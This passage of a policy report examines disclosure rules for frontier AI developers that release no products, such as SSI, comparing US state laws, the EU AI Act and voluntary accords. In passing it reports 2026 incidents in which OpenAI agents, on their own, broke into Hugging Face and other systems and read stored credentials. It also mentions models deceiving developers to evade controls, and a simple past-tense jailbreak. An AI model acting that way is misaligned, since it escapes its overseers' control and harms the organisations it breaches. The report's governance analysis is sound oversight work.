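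The size of the surprise would depend on how far ahead the hidden model was. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the public frontier rose by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If every company had kept its models private during that time, the public would have seen the whole improvement at once. But if only one small company is silent, governments can still follow progress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the silent company's model only matched their public ones, governments might be surprised by who owned it but would learn little about AI in general. The shock Ord describes requires either a secret lead, which would be hard to keep, or for the leading companies to hold back their best models too.

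Ord also suggests that the shock might be milder if the first human-level systems need a lot of inference compute. They might then cost more to run than people cost to employ, and companies could run fewer copies. This would give governments some time to study the systems before they became common, if someone told them the systems existed.

The Medicare case suggests that this time could go to waste. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first read it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The delay did little harm here, but it would be dangerous if a model were still spreading through other systems.

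### Power in a few hands

A group whose AI was much better than anyone else's could use it to gain money, influence or military strength. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how this might happen without the public knowing. If recursive self-improvement began inside a company, its lead would grow and it would have less and less reason to share its models. The people in charge could eventually become powerful enough to weaken democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

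*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises the related danger that insiders could misuse a powerful internal system, and cites work by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, on how AI could make coups easier. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do much of their work, the plotters would need fewer people. The danger would be greater with an internal model that complies with any request. Kwon and Casper say developers often use such models for research.

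Secrecy helps anyone plotting to use AGI to seize power, because courts, legislatures and rival companies can only resist power they know about. A laboratory with 50 staff also has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 5,000, and its founders may have personally chosen every employee.

This is the most speculative of the four concerns. No company is known to have tried this, and a clever model does not by itself control an army or a ministry. To turn its abilities into power, its owners would have to make trades, buy equipment, influence people or break into computers, and other people might notice. The Hugging Face breach makes such break-ins easier to imagine, since the agents gained full control of at least one production machine, but Hugging Face caught them within days. The concern depends on a company having a large, lasting lead, and the history of public models gives little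 reason to expect one soon. But if one did emerge, the harm could be very hard to reverse, so it would be unwise to wait for a clear example.

### SSI's release policy

SSI originally planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. When it launched in June 2024, it said the plan would free its work from short-term commercial pressure and the distraction of product cycles. Mint notes that Sutskever has not promised investors that his ideas will lead to a product or revenue.

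Sutskever was less certain about the plan in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, which he described as a rat race that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might release something sooner, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it is useful for the world to see powerful AI at work. He said people find it hard to imagine such systems from a written description, and he had come to give more weight to releasing AI gradually and in advance. Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, he expected it to introduce the system in stages.

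This is close to Ord's argument, and it carries extra weight because Sutskever has built a company around not releasing products. But he made no commitment, gave no date, and didn't say which abilities a first release would have. A staged release that began with superintelligence would also come too late to give governments the early warning Ord has in mind.

### The case for secrecy

The main advantage of secrecy is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Users sometimes get around such safeguards with tricks as simple as rewriting a harmful request in the past tense. A company that keeps its model private doesn't have to stop the public from doing this. It can also withdraw the model later if it changes its mind. After the Hugging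 Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Barnett's analysis suggests that recovering every copy would have been almost impossible if OpenAI had already published the weights.

Not releasing a system clearly reduces the risk of misuse by the public. It does much less to prevent misuse by employees, and it would not have prevented either of the 2026 incidents, in which nobody outside OpenAI had asked the agents to do anything.

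A company without customers is also free of some commercial pressure. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less careful rival. SSI has no release date to miss, so it can in principle spend an extra six months on safety. But its investors have put in billions of dollars and may still want it to reach superintelligence first. SSI also has no customers to expose its mistakes, and companies often fix problems once the public can see them. Whether a company without a product is more careful overall probably depends on its leaders, and outsiders have little evidence to judge them by.

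Secrecy can also slow the spread of dangerous methods, which is a good reason not to publish the details of a powerful new one. The benefit may be temporary, since researchers change jobs, but even a year's delay could give people time to prepare.

The argument about theft is weaker. A private model needs fewer servers and has no customer accounts for a hacker to exploit, and a thief may overlook a little-known company, though SSI is now too famous to be overlooked. Keeping a model private also does not prevent attacks from within. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems, and in all they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security tools. A company that hides its security arrangements also gives outsiders no chance to find the gaps.

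Many small developers can fairly object that their models are too weak to justify this concern. Few neolabs have shown that they can come close to the frontier, and asking all of them for detailed safety reports would waste their time and the regulator's. That is a good reason to exempt weak models, but somebody other than the developer has to be able to check which models are weak. A model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. Thinking Machines was about 11 months behind the frontier in July 2026. A developer that stayed that far behind would have models comparable to those in the Hugging Face breach by about June 2027. Defences should be better by then, which might reduce the danger but would not eliminate it.

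Nearly all of these benefits come from keeping a model away from the public, competitors and thieves, so they don't depend on hiding its existence from a regulator. SSI could tell a few officials how its model performed in dangerous-capability tests, how it protects the weights and whether any agent had broken its limits, without giving anyone outside the company access to the model or revealing how it trained it. SSI would still have no customers to serve or release dates to meet.

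Confidential reporting has its own risks. Officials can leak information, and a government database of the most capable secret models would attract spies. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for test results and incident reports and leaving the weights and most technical details with the company. A harder problem is that a government might want to seize power with a company's help. If only the head of government and a few loyal officials knew about the model, confidential reports would do nothing to prevent this. Giving a legislature or an independent court access to the reports would make such a plot more difficult, though more people could then leak the information.

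## Which existing laws and agreements reach these companies

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI developers. A company like Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would fall under them once it began to train a large enough model. But as long as it had no revenue and released nothing, it would have very few duties and would face no fine under these laws for neglecting them. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold but mostly concerns models that reach the market. China regulates services offered to the public, and the United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute.

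### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives a start date of 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026, and most of its provisions also start on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

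AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, has nearly the same definitions as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, so a company can become one long before it releases anything. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

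The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Running a finished model is not training, so a company could make its model stronger with extra inference compute, as Ord describes, without getting closer to the threshold. The texts don't make clear whether computation used to generate training data counts.

It is less clear whether the California and New York laws cover a company that builds on someone else's open-weight model. Their definitions of a frontier developer refer to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own computation counts. If so, a neolab could adapt a very large open model with a little extra training and stay outside both laws. However, the clause that includes the original training run could support the opposite reading.

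An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party. A large firm therefore can't escape the main duties by putting its AI research in a subsidiary without revenue. The rule also covers sister companies, so if Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, the fund's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's total. But a minority investor doesn't normally control a company, so NVIDIA's stake in SSI probably wouldn't make SSI a large frontier developer.

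Money from investors isn't normally revenue either. None of the acts defines "gross revenues", but even if the term included interest, SSI would probably stay below the threshold. If it kept all of its roughly $8 billion in the bank at 4%, it would earn $320 million a year.

### What every frontier developer must do

The Illinois act requires every frontier developer in the state to report incidents, whatever its revenue, and the same is true of the laws in California and New York. Law firms don't always make clear which duties apply to every frontier developer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, for example, lists incident reporting among the obligations of large frontier developers.

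The table shows how the states differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident (every frontier developer) | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
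| Ownership statement (large developers only) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit (large developers only) | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority in any of the three states.

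"Critical safety incident" has a narrow meaning. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

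These laws would therefore not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had been hurt. Other laws, such as those on personal data, might require a report, but the weights themselves are not personal records. This is a serious gap for a secret model, because the state might not know that the model existed until the thief used it.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 also fell outside California's reporting rules. A month later, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wants developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. Its proposal would fit the Hugging Face case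 well, but it would have little force against smaller developers unless they were also subject to penalties.

Every frontier developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A company that says nothing about the subject can't break this rule. SSI has said it will keep safety ahead of capability, but that promise is so general that a prosecutor would have trouble proving it false.

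A developer must also publish a transparency report, but only when it deploys a model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a private sale to one customer would count. Discovery Loop, which shares early results with a small group of companies, would have to publish a transparency report if it let one of them use a frontier model for ordinary work. Giving a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so SSI could let METR or a government institute test a secret model without having to publish a report.

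A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to register with any of the three states. It could train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and use it internally for a year without ever having to tell a state official that the model existed, unless a reportable incident occurred.

### What only large developers must do

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. Of the three laws, only New York's explicitly requires a description "in detail".

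These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, whether or not they release the model. The state doesn't specify how thorough these assessments must be. A company that made none would have nothing to summarise, though it could be breaking its own framework, which is itself a violation.

The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws in all three states. The framework is public but need not name individual models. So a large company could obey all these rules while the public knew nothing about its best model. That is reasonable if the purpose is to inform officials without revealing secrets, but regulators then have to read the summaries carefully, because outside researchers can't see them.

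New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement. If the company is privately held, the statement must name anyone with a stake of 5% or more. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which would be trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A company like SSI would not be on either list.

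The Illinois General Assembly went further by requiring an annual audit from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to the unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the act, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still get a good report.

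Fines for breaking the main rules apply only to large developers. In California, for instance, SB 53 requires a frontier developer with no revenue to report critical safety incidents, but sets no penalty for failing to do so. The attorney general might try to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices instead, but it is unclear whether that would work. Employees could sue under SB 53's whistleblower clauses, which cover every frontier developer.

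Government projects are largely outside these laws. New York and Illinois define "person" to cover companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a federal agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer under either state's law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could override a reporting duty. New York also exempted accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

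New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SSI's American office is in Silicon Valley, so California's law is the most likely to apply to it. If SSI trained and used a model entirely in Israel, California would find it harder to enforce even the duties that clearly applied.

### No federal statute yet

President Trump revoked a 2023 order that had required developers to report very large training runs to the federal government, and Congress has not replaced it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

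The Trump administration has instead tried to limit what states can do. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement about when federal rules override state ones. None of these is a statute, and none has repealed the three frontier laws.

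The White House has been more successful at stopping new state laws. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat there and plans to reintroduce the bill.

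The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

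The bill would not have closed the gap for companies without revenue. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a company would count as a large frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The spending total in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) covers training, modification, security and evaluation, so SSI could plausibly reach the $1 billion threshold. But SSI has no revenue, so it would still not count as a large frontier developer. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by rule, which would exempt more companies.

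In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. The new version would also reportedly expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Discovery Loop and Recursive want AI to automate AI research, but the bill's revenue test exempts them. The bill is more likely to pass in 2027 than it was before, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and Trump could veto it.

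### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test and a much lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that the model will pass it. The provider can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

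Providers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with no revenue could therefore owe up to €15 million, whereas it would owe no fine under the American state laws.

However, these duties mainly apply to a company that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity. Supplying it free of charge can count. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, as well as models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. SSI would have a good argument that an unreleased model is still in development. But a company that planned to sell its model in Europe might have to notify the Commission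 before it finished training.

Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights aren't affected. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, internal use therefore counts if it is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. For example, if a bank trained a large model and used it to decide which customers in France get loans, the Act would probably apply even if the bank never released the model. It probably would not apply if the bank's researchers used the model only to write experimental code.

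Using a model to do AI research is harder to classify. If a company sells products in Europe and its internal model does most of the work of building them, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to those products. This argument would be stronger against OpenAI or Google than against SSI, which has no product. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* explores several ways to read the Act as covering internal models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

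The research exemption is also relevant to AMI Labs, LeCun's Paris-based company, which is doing only research in its first year. The Act is easier to enforce against the company because it is in Europe, but its location does not by itself mean that its experimental models are on the market.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules explicitly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

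Lin Junyang's company 语用科技 could therefore train a very large model for its own research without triggering these particular duties. It would have to comply once it offered a chatbot to the public. Chinese officials may still know more about such a company than the published rules suggest, since they can use informal contacts and broad powers under data and security laws. Outsiders cannot reliably tell how much officials know.

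The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators and general laws, such as those on data protection and competition. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. Expert staff at the government's AI Security Institute test frontier models, but only with the developers' consent. If SSI opened an office in London and refused to give the institute access to its model, no frontier AI law would compel the company to do so.

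### Three companies under the same laws

Three hypothetical companies show how much legal coverage depends on revenue, compute and release. Companies A and B have no revenue. Company A has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and Company B has trained one with 5 × 10^25. Company C, a subsidiary of a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it internally. None of the three has given its model to anyone else.

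The table assumes each company does some of its work in each of the three states, has no government contract and is not a university. It includes the Illinois duties that start in 2028. "Never arises" means the company would have the duty if it deployed the model or, in China, if it offered a service to the public.

| Duty | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the three states | Yes, but no fine | No | Yes |
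| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk (three states) | Yes, but no fine | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a new model (three states) | Never arises | No | Never arises |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for a new model (three states) | No | No | Never arises |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (three states) | No | No | Yes |
| Send the states summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | No | Yes |
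| File an ownership statement (New York and Illinois) | No | No | Yes |
| Pay for an annual independent audit (Illinois) | No | No | Yes |
| Notify the European Commission | Probably not, unless it plans an EU release | Probably not, unless it plans an EU release | Only if its internal use counts as placing the model on the market, or it plans an EU release |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (EU) | Probably not | Probably not | Only if its internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
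| Complete a security assessment and file algorithms (China) | Never arises | Never arises | Never arises |
| Comply with a frontier AI statute (UK) | None exists | None exists | None exists |

Company A would have to report a disaster, but it wouldn't have to explain beforehand how it was trying to prevent one. If it released the model, it would have to publish basic facts about it in all three states, but still not a safety framework or its test results.

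Company B has no duties under any of the state laws, even though its model could be very capable. Its training compute is close to Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5, and a company could probably match GPT-5 today with much less compute. DeepSeek's R1 fell below even the EU's threshold.

Company C has most of the duties. State officials would receive its risk assessments, and from 2028 an auditor would examine its compliance. The states could therefore learn much more about a hidden model at a subsidiary of a large firm than about the same model at Company A. The public would see Company C's framework and its name on two lists, but might not learn that it had a new model.

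### Why the threshold is revenue

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose serious risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

There are good reasons to spare small companies the heaviest duties. A team of 50 has few people available for legal work, while a large company can spread the cost of a framework over millions of customers. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to train models with over 10^26 operations, and many of them will be far behind the leaders. A revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off these companies. Revenue is also familiar and accountants can check it, whereas companies could dispute which research costs count as spending on a frontier model.

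But revenue measures how much a company sells, which can be very different from how capable its models are. The legislators' reason applies to companies that are both small and behind the frontier. If SSI reached the frontier with no revenue, it would be exempt from most of the law.

The compute threshold excludes most companies that could not afford to comply. A company that can pay about $140 million for a single run of 10^26 operations can surely pay a few people to write a safety framework and test the model for dangerous abilities. An annual audit might cost more, but probably still only a small fraction of the price of the chips.

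The revenue test can also take effect late because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that launched a product in January 2027 and earned $600 million by December would not become a large frontier developer until 2028. For most of 2027, it could sell a frontier model to millions of people without publishing a safety framework. The main duties might never apply to a company that sells nothing.

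The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 placed its main duties on companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Company A would have qualified, since its final training run alone would cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, which made the two states' laws more consistent but excluded companies with large budgets and no product.

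The exemption has probably done little harm so far, because no company without revenue has shown that it has a frontier model. SSI plans to multiply its computing power by ten, which makes that record a less reliable guide to the future. If SSI's research succeeds, California will have to change the law quickly or receive much less information from SSI than it gets from larger companies.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers", a description that would fit a company with $8 billion, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only make recommendations, so any change to the threshold would need a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) counts the choice of which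 companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Voluntary agreements

Voluntary agreements could reach companies that the laws miss, but so far they mostly include companies that already have legal duties. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. Microsoft, Amazon and the five neolabs compared earlier (SSI, Thinking Machines, Discovery Loop, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes) did not sign. NVIDIA, which has invested in at least two of those neolabs, signed only for itself.

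A 2026 executive order also created a voluntary federal regime for frontier models. Neolabs can legally stay out of it, and it is unclear whether any of the five has joined.

Testing agreements with governments are more useful for hidden models because they can give officials direct access. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before their public release. Neither institute requires a company to have a product, so SSI could make a similar agreement. None of the five neolabs is publicly known to have made one, but a secretive company might not announce it.

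The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and information about threats, is less suitable for a company like SSI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. At its launch, the Forum limited membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. Read literally, this rule excludes a company that has released nothing, however capable its models are.

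Other voluntary schemes have been open to companies without hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set out the risks they would consider intolerable. The signatories included the leading chatbot companies, China's Zhipu AI, and Inflection AI, which was much reduced by then. None of the five neolabs existed yet.

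A company can sign a voluntary agreement in weeks, and the agreement can cover internal models that laws don't. These agreements are weakest when a developer has a strong reason to stay silent. A company that sells its models may want a government institute's approval to reassure customers, but a company with no customers gains much less from it. Its investors could make outside testing a condition of funding, though there is no public sign that SSI's investors have done so.

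## What should trigger a duty to disclose, and what should be disclosed

A disclosure law needs a trigger, a fact about a company or its model that makes disclosure mandatory. California, New York and Illinois use training compute and revenue, so a well-funded company with no product to sell can train a frontier model and tell officials almost nothing about it. Lawmakers could also use a company's total computing power, its research spending, the money it has raised or the measured abilities of its models. Each of these would miss some developers worth watching or burden others unnecessarily.

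### Six possible triggers

Developers can measure their own training compute by counting chips and hours, and can estimate the total before a run begins. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute as an appealing trigger because it correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, is fairly easy to define and check, and is expensive enough that a threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, regulators could track chips and roughly predict the next model's abilities.

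Training compute has since become a worse guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also ask whether a failed run counts if the developer restarts it from a saved copy, whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning while people use it, and whether the law should also cover a smaller model built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

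A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates the total compute available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It forecasts, with 90% confidence, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would cover fewer companies than models, but many of those companies would be well behind the frontier. A threshold that rose with the largest known training run would exempt most of them, along with some models that had looked dangerous a year or two earlier.

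A company's total compute, owned or rented, could trigger a duty to disclose. The company, its chip supplier and its cloud provider know this total, often months before there is a model to test. This trigger would cover a company that used its chips for thousands of small automated experiments instead of one big run. However, one cannot infer the chips' purpose from their number, because a firm that runs somebody else's model for millions of customers may need as many as a frontier laboratory.

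Accountants can measure research spending, usually after the end of the year, although a law could also count planned spending. Deciding which research counts is the difficult part. A frugal company could also train a very large model and stay well below a $1 billion threshold, because at $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 chips for a year or pay for seven runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but it comes late, and a company without a product may never have any. A trigger based on money raised would apply earlier. In the United States, a company that sells shares privately normally has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale, perhaps a year or more before it trains a large model. But this trigger would also cover companies that raise billions for robots or leave the money in the bank, and it would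 miss a firm that pays for research from its profits.

Measured capability is the trigger closest to what regulators care about. The developer, a government institute or an independent tester can measure it, but only once there is a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Supporters want a public body to set the standard. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, develop a definition that changes with the technology. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres could assess models, because they don't depend on developers for money. Both proposals would make the measurements more trustworthy, but testers would still need to know that a model exists.

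### Four developers under each trigger

The comparison below assumes that each trigger works alone and that all four organisations are within the law's reach. The thresholds are:

- 10^26 FLOP for one model;
- 10^20 operations per second across all of a company's chips, or 100,000 chips at 10^15 each;
- $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI research;
- $500 million in yearly revenue;
- $1 billion raised from investors in total;
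- a model as good as the best public one of a year earlier.

The last two are illustrative. SSI and DeepSeek are the developers a good trigger should catch, and the other two should be exempt.

| Trigger | SSI today | DeepSeek in 2024 | University laboratory | Large firm building on others' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably missed until its first very large run | Missed | Exempt | Exempt |
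| Compute owned or rented | Unknown; possibly caught after its expansion | Missed | Exempt | Needlessly caught if it controls enough chips |
| Research spending | Probably caught once it expands | Probably missed | Exempt | Exempt if the definition leaves out application work |
| Revenue | Missed | Probably missed | Needlessly caught if the whole university's income counts | Needlessly caught |
| Money raised | Caught | Missed | Exempt | Needlessly caught if investors have put in enough |
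| Measured capability | Unknown, since no outside test is public | Caught in December 2024 | Needlessly caught if it adapts a strong open model | Exempt if only the original developer counts |

DeepSeek is the hardest case. Its 10,000 A100 chips and 2,048 H800s could together perform about 5 × 10^18 operations per second, a twentieth of the threshold. It had no outside investors. Its V3 model was good enough to meet the capability test, but by then anyone could download it. If DeepSeek had kept V3 private, only its own test results could have shown that it had to report.

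A model trained with little compute can still be unsafe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A weakness of the capability test is that it could cover a university laboratory that did little of the development itself. A laboratory that downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 and adapted it slightly would have had a model about four months behind the frontier, almost entirely because of Moonshot's work. The law would need to exempt small changes to a public model, but a company could then seek the exemption by arguing that its own changes were small.

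A sensible law could use several triggers, some carrying heavier duties than others. A company that raised a lot of money or spent heavily on research could be required to file a short notice giving its name, total compute and any very large training runs it planned. It would have to file a full safety report only if it then trained a model above the compute threshold or found that its model was highly capable. SSI would have to file the notice now. Some application firms would file one needlessly, but the burden would be small. These triggers would still have missed DeepSeek until it finished V3.

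### The proposal to regulate companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the duty on the company itself, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and also consider triggers based on compute spending or a combination of tests.

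They compare AI to banking. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug law focuses on the individual product because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI is more like banking in both respects.

Some dangers also come from how a company operates or combines its models, rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Or it might have a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Combining the two could be much more dangerous than using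 either alone.

Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. An entity-based law could require a company to report at fixed intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it was training, storing or using. This is the most useful part of the proposal for overseeing a company with no product, because the duty to report wouldn't depend on a release.

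Companies might try to escape such a law by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by looking at who really controls the companies. They expect evasion to be especially obvious in AI because few firms can claim to be at the frontier. Their answer is good for today's leading companies but less reassuring for a company that few people have heard of.

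They concede more to the objection that a spending test would miss dangerous models behind the frontier. They agree that regulating a few rich companies wouldn't be enough if many developers could build models that helped people make biological weapons. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure and perhaps writing separate rules for other groups of developers, but admit they have no "very good answer" to the wider problem. They still think the frontier needs its own rules, because new kinds of risk may appear there first.

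The proposal would fix the revenue problem for a company as rich as SSI is about to become. It would do little about most neolabs, since the 29 that The Economist counted had raised only $23 billion in total. A threshold of $200 million a year would cover more of them and would still be higher than the cost of one run of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour. It would also cover more companies with mediocre models, so it would be better suited to requiring a short notice than a full report.

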